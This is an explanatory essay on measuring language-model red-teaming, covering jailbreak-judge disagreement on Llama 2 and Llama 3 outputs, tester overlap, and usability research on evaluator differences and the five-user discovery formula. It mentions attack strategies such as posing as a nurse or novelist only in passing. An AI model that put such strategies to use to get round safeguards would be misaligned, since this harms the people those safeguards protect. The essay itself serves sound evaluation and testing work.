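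The choice of judge even reversed a comparison between the two models. A classifier from the HarmBench benchmark gave success rates of 4.4% for Llama 2 and 1.9% for Llama 3, while OpenAI's moderation tool gave 3.5% and 7.7%. The human labels showed little difference (4.2% and 5.0%). Only the moderation tool's gap remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and it came largely from false positives. The tool flagged 34 Llama 3 outputs that the human did not count as successes, and 32 of those were apparently refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons.

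Other disagreements were about what counts as harm. When asked for fake news, Llama 3 produced an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear. Two of the classifiers flagged it for violence, while another classifier and one of the GPT-4o judges treated it as parody. Some judges mainly score whether the model followed the instruction, and others whether the result could hurt anyone. The success rate also depends on the threshold. For the same harm scores on a scale of 1 to 5, it was 4.6% when scores of 3 or higher counted and 1.3% when only 5s did.

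The experiment was small. It used one dataset, two old models and a single human annotator, whose labels Wan and colleagues offer as a reference point rather than the truth. Its percentages won't carry over to current systems, but borderline outputs will still be a problem because any judge has to set a cutoff somewhere.

Using the same judge for everybody is necessary, but it doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. If $\alpha$ is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

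$$\text{TPR} \cdot \alpha + \text{FPR} \cdot (1 - \alpha)$$

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of harmless outputs that it wrongly counts. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both fail half the time and the judge is right about 80% of the outputs from each. The measured rates are still 60% and 46%, because the judge errs towards "harmful" on one system and towards "harmless" on the other. The same could happen with two red-teamers if one of them favours a style of attack that confuses the judge.

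Sometimes the request itself is not harmful. One widely used set of test prompts included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. It also included ten prompts about political activities, and Chouldechova and colleagues judged that an answer would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of them.

They conclude that two success rates are comparable only if both estimate the same kind of quantity and both measure it accurately. They rightly exempt red-teaming that aims only to show that a failure exists, since a developer should fix an answer that could kill someone however rarely the model gives it. But overlap between testers is a measurement, so it needs the same care as a comparison of success rates.

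### Settling the rules before counting

A workable rule is to fix the level of description and the test of success before counting, then report overlap at two levels. If the people matching findings choose the level after seeing them, they can make a team look consistent by merging findings generously, or productive by splitting them.

The test of success should specify what counts as harm, who or what will judge it, the cutoff, and how many attempts each prompt gets. Wan and colleagues also recommend checking an automated judge against a small set of human labels, and considering a second judge when comparing attacks or models. The matching instructions should specify what makes two findings the same and what to do when in doubt. It would be sensible to have two people match a sample independently to check how much the result depends on the matcher.

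Counting matches at both a broad and a specific level is better than using one level, because people agree much more readily about broad categories. According to MeasuringU, when ten usability experts classified problems with a six-level scheme called the User Action Framework, their agreement was almost perfect at the top two levels and only fair at the most specific. A figure based on broad categories therefore depends less on who does the matching, but it hides differences that a developer needs to know about.

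The narrow level should sit inside the broad one, but strategy does not sit inside harm, or harm inside strategy. A red team could instead use the kind of harm as its broad level and the combination of harm and strategy as its narrow one. Testers A and B would then have 50% agreement on harms and 20% on combinations. The difference shows that they reached some of the same harms through different strategies, so a safeguard that only blocks people who pretend to be nurses would still let the novelist through.

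## Why do evaluators of the same system find different problems?

One evaluator may report a problem that another misses because of skill, repertoire or chance. The evaluator who found it may be more skilled at finding problems in general. The two may be equally skilled but have different repertoires, meaning that they look in different places or know about different kinds of problems. Or the difference may be due to chance, and on another day the evaluator who missed this problem would have noticed it and missed something else.

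Let $p_{ij}$ be the probability that tester $i$ detects failure $j$. A more skilled tester generally has higher values of $p_{ij}$ across failures. Testers with different repertoires have high values for different failures. Chance matters whenever $p_{ij}$ lies between 0 and 1, because the same tester can find the failure in one session and miss it in the next.

Suppose a system has 100 failures and a tester finds 40 of them. If testers differed only in skill, a stronger one who found 60 would find the same 40 plus 20 more, and the weaker tester's work would add nothing. If they differed only in repertoire, the first tester would find the same 40 every time, but a colleague with other habits might find a different 40. If everyone had a 40% chance of finding each failure, a second session would add 24 new ones on average (40% of the remaining 60), no matter who ran it. So choosing better testers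 helps when skill varies, choosing testers with different habits helps when repertoire varies, and repeating the work helps when chance affects what each session finds.

### Some people find more

Nielsen (1992), in *Finding usability problems through heuristic evaluation*, gave three groups the same printed dialogue between a bank's telephone system and a customer. The customer tries to move $1,000 between two accounts by pressing keys, and learns only at the end that the function is unavailable. The dialogue had 16 known problems. The 31 computer science students with no training in interface design each found 22% of them on average, the 19 usability specialists found 41%, and the 14 usability specialists who also had experience with telephone systems found 60%.

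The gap between the students and the ordinary specialists looks like a difference in skill. The specialists did at least as well on each of the 16 problems. Their advantage was small on the three worst problems, which more than half of the students found, and larger on subtler ones such as inconsistent wording.

People with the same training also differ in how many problems they find. In Nielsen and Molich's four experiments, an evaluator at the upper quartile reported roughly twice as many problems as one at the lower quartile. To see whether the same people did well each time, they had 34 students evaluate a savings bank's telephone system and another for bus information. Students' scores on one system explained about a third of the variation in their scores on the other ($R^2 = 0.33$), which Nielsen and Molich called "a very weak correlation". In *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of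 Usability Problems*, Nielsen and Landauer (1993) reported the same result as a correlation of .57 and took it as a sign that some people tend to be better evaluators than others with the same expertise.

Both descriptions are fair. The true stability of skill could be higher or lower than .57. The average student found only about seven problems in the bus system, so one or two lucky finds could move someone well up the ranking. Such luck lowers the correlation even if ability is perfectly stable. But the two systems were much alike, and Nielsen and Molich thought performance would probably be less consistent across more varied interfaces.

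Differences in effort can also look like differences in skill. In *Heuristic evaluation* (Hvannberg, Law and Lárusdóttir, 2007), 20 people, nearly all final-year computer science students, evaluated a website where teachers share course materials. The correlation between hours spent and problems reported was .48. One evaluator, who apparently lacked motivation, reported no problems. Part of the correlation may arise because people with more problems to report need more time to write them up.

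Cognitive style also seems to affect how much people find. Psychologists call people field-independent if they easily pick out a detail from its surroundings, such as a simple shape hidden in a complicated drawing, and field-dependent if they tend to take in the whole. *Effect of Evaluators' Cognitive Style on Heuristic Evaluation* (Ling and Salvendy, 2009) compared ten evaluators of each type. The field-independent group did significantly better on thoroughness (the share of real problems that an evaluator finds) and validity (the share of reported problems that are real). They also found the work easier, while the field-dependent group felt more guided by the method.

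Field-independent and field-dependent evaluators differed in how much they found and how accurate they were, but this doesn't show that they found different kinds of problems. There is some evidence that they worked differently. Ling's doctoral thesis, *Advances in heuristic usability evaluation method*, reported that field-independent evaluators used more analytical approaches. On this evidence, a company has a reason to prefer field-independent evaluators but not much reason to mix the two styles.

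### Do weak evaluators find things that strong ones miss?

Differences in skill don't fully explain why evaluators find different problems. If they did, each evaluator would find everything that weaker evaluators found. Nielsen and Molich ranked evaluators by how many problems they found, and problems by how many evaluators found them. Some poor evaluators found hard problems, and some good evaluators overlooked easy ones.

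They also found that ranking evaluators by skill and problems by difficulty adds little when predicting who will find which problem. Guessing that each evaluator did what most evaluators did on a problem, whether that was finding it or missing it, was right about 80% of the time, averaged over all the problems. Assuming a strict order of skill and difficulty raised the figure only to 85%.

In the bank dialogue, a weak evaluator found a hard problem. The menu announces "Enter one for account information", so callers have to remember each number before they know what it is for. One of the 31 students noticed this, while 17 of the 19 ordinary usability specialists missed it. Nielsen missed it too, and added it and five other problems to the list after reading the evaluators' reports.

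In *The Value of Multiple Evaluators in Heuristic Evaluations*, Sauro reports a small experiment with a similar result. Two experts, each with over 30 years' experience, and two newcomers given a short introduction to the method evaluated two car-rental websites. They found 22 issues in total. One newcomer and one expert tied for the most, with 68% of the issues each, and 27% of the issues came only from newcomers. One newcomer looked for a satellite navigation unit and a child seat under "see car details", but the site offered them on the next page. Someone more used to such sites might never have looked in the wrong place, and so might have missed the problem.

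These cases rule out skill as the only cause, but they don't prove that the evaluators had different repertoires, because chance would also produce lists in which each evaluator found problems the other missed. Better evidence would come from groups that have a known reason to look for different things and whose results differ accordingly.

Nielsen compared specialists who knew telephone systems with specialists who didn't. For five of the sixteen problems, the share of specialists who found the problem differed by at least 30 percentage points between the two groups. On average, 73% of the telephone specialists found each of these five, compared with 32% of the other specialists. For the remaining eleven problems, the averages were 54% and 45%. The five problems therefore account for about two thirds of the telephone specialists' overall advantage.

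Choosing the problems with the largest gaps exaggerates the contrast somewhat, but all five are obviously connected with telephones or sound. One was a menu that skipped from option 1 to option 3. This hardly matters on a screen, where users can see the numbers, but callers who remember that transfers were the second option may well press 2. Nielsen concluded that the telephone specialists weren't necessarily better usability specialists in general. They had experience with this kind of interface, which explains much of what looks like greater skill in the 60% figure.

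### Does a different checklist make people look elsewhere?

Giving evaluators different principles to apply would be an easy way to vary what they look for. Hvannberg and colleagues tested this by giving half of their evaluators Nielsen's heuristics and the other half a set of principles based on cognitive theory. They then watched ten users try the website, which revealed 58 problems. Each half of the evaluators had predicted 21 of these, and together they had predicted 32, so only ten (31% of the 32) were on both lists.

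The two sets of principles may not be the reason the groups using them found different problems. Half of the evaluators using each set wrote their reports on paper and the other half used a web form, and there is little reason to expect a form to send people to different parts of a website. Yet the paper group predicted 18 of the users' problems and the web group predicted 23, with only nine in common. That is 28% of the 32 problems they predicted between them, about the same overlap as between the groups with different principles.

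Sharing a set of principles also made practically no difference to how much individual evaluators agreed. Excluding the evaluator who reported nothing, any-two agreement was 4.7% among people who used Nielsen's heuristics, 4.6% among those who used the other set, and 4.6% among all of them. One likely reason is that many evaluators found a problem first and then struggled to find a principle that fitted it, so they often used the principles to label problems rather than to find them.

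A checklist written for one type of product may help more than a general one. Ling found that evaluators identified more real problems with heuristics designed for online shops than with Nielsen's general set. Again, the difference was in the number of problems found. Of the three influences, only domain knowledge has been clearly linked here to particular kinds of problems.

### The same people on another day

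To measure chance, the same evaluators have to assess the same material twice. Vermeeren, Attema and colleagues, in *Usability problem reports for comparative studies*, describe two pairs of industrial design students who did this with recordings of people trying out an oven's control panel. Both times, the students used a method with a checklist of signs of difficulty, such as a user pressing the wrong button or searching for a function. They waited at least three weeks between passes, without looking at the recordings or their earlier analyses. A professional usability laboratory in Delft had analysed the same sessions with the same method.

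The published percentages imply the following numbers of problems. The comparisons with the laboratory use each pair's second pass.

| Lists compared | Problems on each list | Problems on both | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1, first and second passes | 24 and 25 | 19 | 63% |
| Pair 1 and the laboratory | 25 and 27 | 11 | 27% |
| Pair 2, first and second passes | 38 and 41 | 33 | 72% |
| Pair 2 and the laboratory | 41 and 25 | 15 | 29% |

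Chance explains some of the disagreement, since around a third of the problems that each pair of students found over its two passes appear on only one of its lists. But each pair's two lists matched each other far more closely than they matched the laboratory's, so chance can't explain most of the disagreement between the students and the laboratory. Differences in skill don't explain it well either. Pair 1 and the laboratory found almost the same number of problems but had fewer than half of them in common. Pair 2 found many more problems than the laboratory but still missed ten of the laboratory's 25.

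Two pairs is a small sample, and the students may have remembered some of what they had written three weeks earlier, which would make them look more consistent than they were. Using a recording also removes variation in what users happen to do. Someone who ran a fresh test, or explored the oven again without a recording, would probably repeat fewer problems from their first list.

### Can stricter methods remove the differences?

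In *The evaluator effect*, Hertzum and Jacobsen attribute the differences between evaluators to vague evaluation methods. When the goals of an evaluation are vague, evaluators choose different tasks and so see different parts of the product. Vague procedures lead to anchoring, meaning that evaluators stay too close to their starting point. And if the criteria for a usability problem are vague, evaluators can count anything as a problem.

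If this account is right, removing the vagueness should make evaluators agree more. Agreement does roughly double among evaluators who share test sessions, where the tasks and the evidence are fixed.

Stricter procedures have helped less, as the disagreement in cognitive walkthroughs suggested. The main study by Vermeeren and colleagues tested the effect of procedure more directly. Laboratories in Turkey, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom each tested the oven panel with eight users, following a protocol they had developed together. Each laboratory analysed its recordings in its usual way, then again one to two months later with the checklist method that the students used.

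Any-two agreement between the laboratories was 30.9% both with their own methods and with the shared one. When they used the shared method, the laboratories gave more similar kinds of information about each problem, but they still described different problems. They had watched different users, which could have hidden an improvement in agreement. But the students and the Delft laboratory used the same method on the same recordings, and their agreement was no higher.

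Ling had more success by changing the procedure, at least on one measure. When evaluators worked in pairs with heuristics designed for online shops, their effectiveness rose by more than 17.6% and the variance between evaluators fell by a factor of 3.5. Their performance was therefore more dependable, but this doesn't show that the teams' lists overlapped more, because two teams can get the same effectiveness score by finding entirely different problems.

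It is also hard to know whether evaluators followed the same procedure. In *Ingredients and Meals Rather Than Recipes*, Woolrych, Hornbæk and colleagues (2011) argue that researchers should stop treating evaluation methods as indivisible. Two evaluators who both say they did a heuristic evaluation may have combined quite different ingredients.

Vermeeren and colleagues tried to trace why a laboratory had reported a difficulty in one of its analyses but not the other, which happened in 102 cases. They could not explain 57 of these because the reports were too incomplete, and ten turned out to be mistakes in comparing the reports. Of the remaining 35 cases, 20 came from different criteria for how serious a difficulty had to be or what counted as a usability problem at all. For example, only one of the analyses might count a user's need for a hint as a problem. Five cases came from slips, such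 as failing to hear something a user said. The other ten were false positives, seven of them instances of a single problem.

This supports the idea that criteria matter, but the laboratories had changed methods between the two analyses, so some change in criteria was likely anyway. Tighter rules about what to report made only a small difference to agreement on the airline recordings. Vague goals therefore seem to explain much of the evaluator effect, while vague procedures and criteria seem to explain less than one might hope. Hertzum and Jacobsen don't expect better methods to eliminate the effect, and recommend using several evaluators.

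### Better people, different people or another pass

Because all three causes contribute, the best use of extra money depends on who is already on the team. Skill can matter more than team size. In the bank study, one telephone specialist found 60% of the problems on average, while groups of five students together found 51%.

Adding more people of the same kind also does little about a gap they share. Each ordinary usability specialist had an 11% chance of noticing that the bank's menu read out numbers before options. The chance that at least one of five working independently would notice was about 44%, compared with 71% for a single telephone specialist.

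When Pair 1 analyzed the oven recordings a second time, it added six problems to its list. Including the laboratory's list would have added 16 to the pair's second list. For Pair 2, the repeat added eight problems and the laboratory would have added ten. A new evaluator would have helped Pair 1 much more than a second pass did, but Pair 2, which already found far more problems than the laboratory, gained nearly as much from repeating its own analysis.

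## How many evaluators does the discovery curve call for?

Once a company has chosen a kind of evaluator, it has to decide how many to hire. Usability researchers usually calculate this number with a short formula for the discovery curve.

### The formula

Start with a single problem that each evaluator has probability $p$ of finding. One evaluator misses it with probability $1-p$. Two evaluators working independently both miss it with probability $(1-p)^2$, and $n$ of them all miss it with probability $(1-p)^n$. At least one of them therefore finds it with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. If the product has $N$ problems, all equally easy to find, the expected number that $n$ evaluators find between them is

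$$\text{Found}(n) = N\left(1-(1-p)^n\right)$$

Suppose there are 40 problems and each evaluator has a probability $p$ of 0.3 of finding any given one. The first evaluator finds 12 on average, which leaves 28. The second also finds 12 on average, but only 8.4 of them are new (30% of the remaining 28). The third adds 5.9. Every evaluator works equally well, and the curve flattens only because there are fewer problems left to find.

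To plan a test, choose the share $D$ of the problems that the team should find, set $1-(1-p)^n$ equal to $D$, and solve for $n$:

$$n = \frac{\ln(1-D)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

With $p$ at 0.3, finding 80% of the problems takes five evaluators, 90% takes seven and 99% takes 13. The total $N$ drops out of the calculation, so a planner needs a target and a value for $p$ but doesn't need to know how many problems exist.

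The convenience depends on three strong assumptions. First, one person's findings must not affect another's. Nielsen and Landauer thought this reasonable for heuristic evaluation, where people inspect the interface separately, but less certain for user tests, where the same experimenter often watches every session and may recognise a subtle problem only after seeing several users run into it. Second, a single $p$ must apply to every problem and every evaluator, the assumption critics have attacked most. Third, $N$ must stay fixed, so everyone must examine the same version of the product under the same conditions. Sauro warns in *Will Five Users Really Find 85% Of All Usability Problems?* that if the users or the tasks change, the count starts again from zero.

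Nielsen and Landauer also assumed that finding one problem doesn't change the chance of finding another. The expected number of problems found is the same without this assumption, but if some problems tend to turn up together, that number will vary more from team to team.

### Fitting the curve to real tests

James Lewis of IBM proposed a very similar formula in 1982, according to MeasuringU's *Deriving a Problem Discovery Sample Size* (2008). Robert Virzi published the best-known early evidence in 1990 and 1992. *The Science of Usability Testing* (Fox, 2015) describes two of Virzi's tests. In one, 20 students using an electronic calendar revealed 40 problems. In the other, 12 members of the public using a voicemail system revealed 13.

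Virzi then drew many random groups of each size from the people tested, counted the distinct problems each group had revealed, and averaged the counts. On average, groups of four or five revealed about 80% of the problems found with the whole sample.

Nielsen and Landauer fitted the formula to eleven studies in 1993, five of them user tests and six heuristic evaluations. The curves fit closely, with $R^2$ of at least 0.93 in every case, but the fitted values of $p$ ranged from 0.12 to 0.58, with a mean of 0.31. Nielsen and Landauer suggested that $p$ might vary with the product, the method, the skill of the evaluators and the stage of development, among other factors. A rough first design is likely to have plenty of obvious problems, and polishing it leaves mostly subtle ones. The quality of the test matters too. In an earlier study of think-aloud tests, Nielsen found a correlation of 0.76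 between how well people ran the test and how many problems they found.

The lowest value, 0.12, came from a test of an office system that combined a spreadsheet, a word processor and other programs. Fifteen users revealed 145 problems, and 76 of those affected only one user. Lewis, who had supplied the data, published a separate analysis in 1994 using Virzi's techniques. *Estimating Sample Size for Usability Testing* (Cazañas, de San Miguel and Parra, 2017) reports that Lewis's findings agreed with Virzi's, but that Lewis noticed small samples can make $p$ look too high.

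### Where "five users find 85%" comes from

The popular five-user rule comes from putting the mean value of $p$, 0.31, into the formula. Five users then miss $0.69^5$ of the problems, or about 16%, and find the other 84%. Nielsen (2000), in *Why You Only Need to Test with 5 Users*, rounded this to 85% and told readers that they were wasting their time after the fifth user.

The same five users would find only 47% of the problems if $p$ were 0.12, as in the office system, and 99% if it were 0.58. Reaching 85% would take 15 users in the first case and three in the second. So five users is the figure for an average study, and the studies varied widely.

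The bank's telephone dialogue, which Nielsen gave to three groups with different expertise, shows how much can depend on who does the evaluating. Nielsen and Landauer fitted a separate curve to each group:

| Group | Fitted $p$ | Evaluators needed for 80% | Fitted total $N$ | Problems that number would find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.21 | 7 | 12 | 9.7 |
| Usability specialists | 0.38 | 4 | 16 | 13.6 |
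| Specialists who knew telephone systems | 0.58 | 2 | 16 | 13.2 |

Seven students can't replace two telephone specialists, because the students' curve levels off at about 12 problems and the dialogue had 16 known ones. Seven students would find 80% of those 12, which is only about 61% of the 16. The planning formula leaves out $N$, so it doesn't show that the two groups' curves level off at different totals.

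The formula can also give the chance of catching one particular problem, if $p$ is the share of users the problem affects. Sauro, in *Why you only need to test with five users (explained)*, calculates that an 85% chance of seeing a problem takes five users if it affects 31% of people, 18 if it affects 10%, and 189 if it affects 1%. Sauro thinks a typical problem in software already in wide use probably affects less than 10% of users.

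MeasuringU applies the discovery curve to the "butterfly" ballot that confused some Florida voters in the 2000 presidential election. If one voter in ten had trouble with the ballot, a test with five voters would have had about a 41% chance of revealing the problem, and a test would have needed 22 voters for a 90% chance. An analysis of the actual votes suggested that between 0.8% and 1.6% of voters failed to cast the vote they intended. At a rate of 1%, a test needs about 230 voters for a 90% chance of revealing the problem. Few designers would test a form on that many people, but a problem that affects 1% of voters can matter a great deal in a close election.

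### Estimating $p$ from the first few evaluators

Instead of borrowing 0.31 from old studies, a team can try to estimate $p$ from its own early results. Nielsen and Landauer showed how to do this with as few as two evaluators. One evaluator finds $Np$ problems on average, and two find $N(2p-p^2)$. Dividing the second number by the first leaves $2-p$, so

$$p = 2 - \frac{\text{Found}(2)}{\text{Found}(1)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad N = \frac{\text{Found}(1)}{p}$$

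Here $\text{Found}(1)$ is the average length of the two lists, and $\text{Found}(2)$ is the number of distinct problems across both. Suppose two evaluators find ten problems each and 16 between them, so that four are on both lists. Then $p$ is $2 - 16/10$, or 0.4, and $N$ is 25, which suggests that nine problems remain. If whoever compares the lists then decides that one of the four matches was a mistake, there are 17 distinct problems, $p$ falls to 0.3 and $N$ rises to about 33. The estimate of what remains rises from nine problems to about 16.

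With more evaluators, Nielsen and Landauer recommended averaging over all possible pairs, trios and so on, or a large sample of them, then fitting the curve to those averages. The standard deviation of their estimates of $N$ was 21% of the number of problems observed with four people, 11% with five, 9% with six and 5% with ten. They considered the estimates reasonably tight from about six people onwards.

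Estimates can agree with each other and still be wrong. Nielsen and Landauer found that their model slightly underestimated the total number of problems for most interfaces. For example, evaluators had already found 30 problems in a hypothetical telephone directory, but the model's estimate of the total was 26.

Cazañas and colleagues give an example of how badly a small sample can mislead. In one of their two datasets, 17 people tested a web interface and found eight problems, but the first six people found only three of them. On average, each of the six found 39% of those three. A planner who took 0.39 as the value of $p$ would calculate that the six had found 95% of the problems, when they had found 38%. For the same six people, Nielsen and Landauer's equations, averaged over all pairs, give a $p$ of 0.40 and a total of 2.9 problems, slightly fewer than the six had already found.

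Small samples still inflate the estimate, on average, when the order of testers is randomized. Cazañas and colleagues drew 1,000 random orderings and calculated the simple estimate of $p$, the average tester's share of the problems found so far, at each sample size. With five testers it averaged 0.37, compared with 0.21 for all 17. In the other dataset it averaged 0.24 with five testers, compared with 0.11 for the full sample. The five-tester estimates are too high because the total leaves out problems nobody has found. A planner who wants to find 80% of the problems would plan for four testers in the first case and six in the second using those estimates, but seven and 14 using the full samples.

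### What the next evaluator is worth

Nielsen recommended small tests before the formula was available to justify them. In *Guerrilla HCI* (1994), he recalls that he had usually suggested three to five users, based on several case studies, to get most of the benefit of a larger test. He wanted to persuade companies put off by the cost of usability work to do some of it.

Nielsen and Landauer then used the formula to compare costs and benefits. For a medium-large project they assumed 41 problems, a detection probability of 0.31 and a benefit of $15,000 for each problem found. A heuristic evaluation would cost $4,000 to set up, plus $600 for each evaluator. These assumptions give the following figures, with money in US dollars:

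| Evaluators | Problems found | Cost | Benefit | Benefit divided by cost | Benefit added by the last evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.7 | 4,600 | 190,700 | 41 | 190,700 |
| 4 | 31.7 | 6,400 | 475,600 | 74 | 62,600 |
| 5 | 34.6 | 7,000 | 518,800 | 74 | 43,200 |
| 16 | 40.9 | 13,600 | 613,400 | 45 | 730 |
| 17 | 40.9 | 14,200 | 613,900 | 43 | 500 |

The sixteenth evaluator is the last one worth paying for, adding about $730 of benefit for $600. But the ratio of benefit to cost peaks much earlier, at 4.4 evaluators. The ratio is lower with only one evaluator because the set-up cost is large relative to the benefit, and it falls with many because the later ones find almost nothing new. For user tests, at an assumed cost of $3,000 plus $1,000 per user, the fifteenth user was the last one worth paying for, and the ratio peaked at 3.2 users.

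A company with a single chance to test should prefer 16 evaluators to four. Stopping at four saves $7,200 but gives up about $138,000 of benefit. Four is the better choice only if the company has a better use for the money, and Nielsen and Landauer thought designers usually had one. In their view, designers would rarely test one design "to the bitter end" without fixing the problems the first few people found. Fixes often introduce new problems, so it makes sense to save some of the budget to test the next version.

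Nielsen's 2000 article made the same argument to a wider audience. A company that can afford 15 users should run three tests with five users each, he argued, and redesign the product after each test. The formula alone gives no reason to split the users up, since 15 users miss $0.69^{15}$ of the original problems, about 0.4%, whether they come all at once or in three groups. The advantage comes from redesigning between tests. The second test shows whether the fixes worked and what new problems they caused, and its users can reach deeper problems that surface-level ones had hidden.

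Nielsen didn't recommend 15 tests with one user each, partly because every test takes resources to set up and partly because one person's odd behaviour can mislead the designer. The article also recommended more users in total for products with distinct audiences, such as three or four children and three or four parents for a site that both use.

The rule of five was about getting value for money over repeated rounds of design. A red team that gets one chance to examine a model before release is closer to the company choosing between four and 16 evaluators, and the rule is no reason for it to stop at five.

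Even with repeated rounds, the best number depends on the assumptions. When Nielsen and Landauer added a $20,000 cost for producing each new version of the design, the ratio of benefits to costs was highest at 6.7 users or 7.9 evaluators. The value of a problem has less effect than one might expect on how many evaluators are worth paying for. They estimated nine for a small project, where each problem found was worth $1,000, and 21 for a very large one, where each was worth $200,000 and all the costs were doubled. Detection probability makes a bigger difference. If it were 0.12 in the medium-large project and everything else stayed the same, the ratio would be highest at eight evaluators, and up to 38 would be worth paying for.

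Lewis reached a similar conclusion in 1994 with a simulation that also counted the cost of undiscovered problems. *Sample Sizes for Usability Studies* explains that detection probability had the broadest influence on the most profitable sample size. When the probability was about 0.10, the best return came from finding about 86% of the problems, which takes 19 users by the formula. When it was between 0.25 and 0.50, the best target was about 98%, which takes 14 users at 0.25 and six at 0.50.

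Past a certain point, changing the method may be better than adding more people. *Guerrilla HCI* describes a heuristic evaluation of an internal telephone-company system by 11 specialists. The evaluation cost $10,500, and Nielsen put the benefit at $500,000, about 48 times the cost, based largely on the specialists' own guesses about how much time the improvements would save. Using four specialists would have raised the ratio to 53, but by the formula they would have found about a quarter fewer problems.

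The company then spent $2,250 on a test with four users, which revealed four problems that all 11 specialists had missed. Nielsen calculated that the same money would have paid for 4.3 more specialists, who could expect to find about one new problem between them.

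## Why is the sample-size formula disputed?

Nielsen advised companies in a 2000 article to stop at five users. In *Testing web sites*, Spool and Schroeder (2001) watched 49 people do the same task on four large, working websites. They used the rate at which new problems appeared to estimate how many problems each site had. Their results differed sharply from the rules of thumb that practitioners had taken from Virzi and Nielsen.

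Perfetti's *Eight is Not Enough* describes the same firm's test of an online music shop. The 18 users had all bought music online before. Each listed CDs they wanted and received money to buy them. The firm expected the first eight users to reveal 85% of the problems. Instead, new problems kept appearing throughout the test, more than five for each user, and some of the late ones were serious. The firm counted 247 obstacles to buying a CD and estimated that the site had over 600.

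Perfetti writes that the first five users revealed 35% of all the problems. This must mean 35% of the 247 problems found, or about 86, because 35% of 600 would be 210, leaving fewer than three new problems for each later user. If the site had 600 problems, the first five users revealed only about 14% of them.

The formula can reproduce these results if $p$ is about 0.03. Five users would then find 14% of the problems and 18 would find 42%, close to the 247 out of 600. The music shop results are therefore good evidence against assuming that $p$ is 0.31 on a large website, but not against the shape of the curve. The fit doesn't confirm the shape either, because the 600 is itself an extrapolation.

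### The reply about fixed tasks

Perfetti suggests that $p$ was so low because no two users looked for the same product or approached the site in the same way. The formula's defenders can reply that it was never meant for such a test, since Nielsen had written that it holds only for comparable users who use a site in fairly similar ways. Sauro compares open-ended shopping to a survey in which the questions change while people are still answering. Sauro considers five users a useful number when they all do a closed task, such as putting a 40-inch television of a particular brand in the shopping cart.

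Syntagm, a usability consultancy, made a similar point in 2001 and called it a problem of coverage. The model works only when users see the same parts of the system. Even on a single complicated web page, that is uncertain, since one user may study a part that another ignores.

This reply defends the formula by limiting what can be concluded from a test with five users. Sauro accepts that a company that tests only its shopping cart shouldn't be surprised by complaints about its search page. In its article, Syntagm questioned whether fixed tasks were a realistic way to judge a whole site. A red-teamer who may attack a model in any way is in a similar position to the music shoppers, so the reply gives little reason to expect five red-teamers to be enough.

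Adding tasks may also be better than adding users. According to Human Factors International, a usability training and consulting firm, researchers in the later debate concluded that the number of tasks users attempt is a better predictor of the number of problems found than the number of users is.

The critics and defenders disagreed less in practice than their titles suggest. In *Usability Myths Need Reality Checks*, Schroeder points out that neither of the original papers had claimed that five users were enough for all software, and thinks the results of small tests were incomplete but still accurate. Perfetti suggests bringing in one or two users every week rather than running a single test with 90. This is similar to Nielsen's advice to run many small tests.

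Other researchers often dropped the qualifications. *Reviewing and Extending the Five-User Assumption* (Borsci, Macredie and colleagues, 2013) examined 50 publications from 2001 onwards that cited Nielsen and Landauer's model. Thirty-one adopted the five-user assumption, often after acknowledging its limits, and 19 criticised it.

### One group of five can be unlucky

Even if five users find 85% of the problems on average, the particular group of five that a company hires may find far fewer. Faulkner (2003), in *Beyond the five-user assumption*, tested 60 users and then drew random groups from them. Some groups of five found 99% of the problems, but others found only 55%. The worst group of ten found 80%, and the worst group of 20 found 95%.

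That spread is wider than the simple formula predicts. Suppose a product has 40 problems, every user has a 0.31 chance of finding each one, and each discovery is independent of the others. Groups of five would find 84% of the problems on average, with a standard deviation of about six percentage points. A group that found 55% would be five standard deviations below the average. Groups vary more in practice because some users find much more than others and some problems tend to turn up together.

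Faulkner's percentages are probably too favourable, because they are shares of only the problems that the 60 users found. The worst result also depends on how many groups Faulkner drew, since more draws give more chances of an unlucky one. Both points suggest that a group of five could do even worse than Faulkner's worst. Even if five users are enough on average, a company that tests only once could get a bad group.

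Woolrych and Cockton (2001), in *Why and when five test users aren't enough*, argued that the formula makes unwarranted assumptions about how much people differ. When they re-examined their own data, the formula held for simple counts of problems. But even a test with nearly twice the recommended number of users could have been highly misleading about how often each problem occurred and how severe it was.

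A later article, *Sale Must End* (Cockton and Woolrych, 2002), returned to this study, which had 12 users. Random groups of six users would have given widely different views of which problems existed, how common they were and how much they mattered. So two groups can report the same number of problems and still give a designer different priorities.

The usual defence of small tests is that "some data is better than no data", advice quoted in *How To Specify the Participant Group Size for Usability Studies*, a guide for practitioners. The guide notes that Woolrych and Cockton might object to drawing any conclusions from an unreliable study. They do accept small tests for improving a design between versions, but are much less willing to use them for a final verdict or a comparison with a competitor. They also dispute how much a small test saves, because planning and analysis generally take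 longer than the sessions.

Their data on expert inspection include false alarms, which the discovery curve leaves out. As they pooled more analysts' predictions, thoroughness rose but validity fell, because each analyst also contributed false alarms. Effectiveness, which they define as thoroughness multiplied by validity, peaked at seven analysts, stayed level at eight and then declined slightly. Discarding the 13 predictions that only one analyst made would have removed nine false alarms but also four real problems.

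### Why unequal problems flatten the curve

The main mathematical objection is to the single value of $p$. In *Analysis of Combinatorial User Effect in International Usability Tests*, Law and Hvannberg (2004) tested a platform that universities and companies use to exchange teaching materials. They analysed results from 17 people who used it in English, German, Icelandic or Slovenian, and found 88 problems, not counting translation errors.

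The average user met 14% of the 88 problems, so by the formula it would take 11 users to find 80% of them. Severe problems were easier to find, at 21% per user, but five users would have revealed only 68% of them. Law and Hvannberg argued that even the 14% figure was probably inaccurate, because the test broke two of the formula's assumptions. The tasks weren't independent of each other, and some problems were much easier to find than others.

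When some problems are harder to find than others, putting their average $p$ into the formula makes the test look more complete than it is. Suppose a product has 100 problems, half with a detection probability of 0.5 and half with 0.02. The average is 0.26, so the formula predicts that five testers will find $1-0.74^5$, or 78%, of the problems.

In fact, the five testers find 97% of the easy problems ($1-0.5^5$) and 10% of the hard ones ($1-0.98^5$). That is about 48 of the 50 easy problems and five of the 50 hard ones, or 53% of the total.

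| Testers | Formula with the average $p$ | True share found | Easy half | Hard half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 26% | 50% | 2% |
| 5 | 78% | 53% | 97% | 10% |
| 10 | 95% | 59% | almost 100% | 18% |
| 15 | 99% | 63% | almost 100% | 26% |
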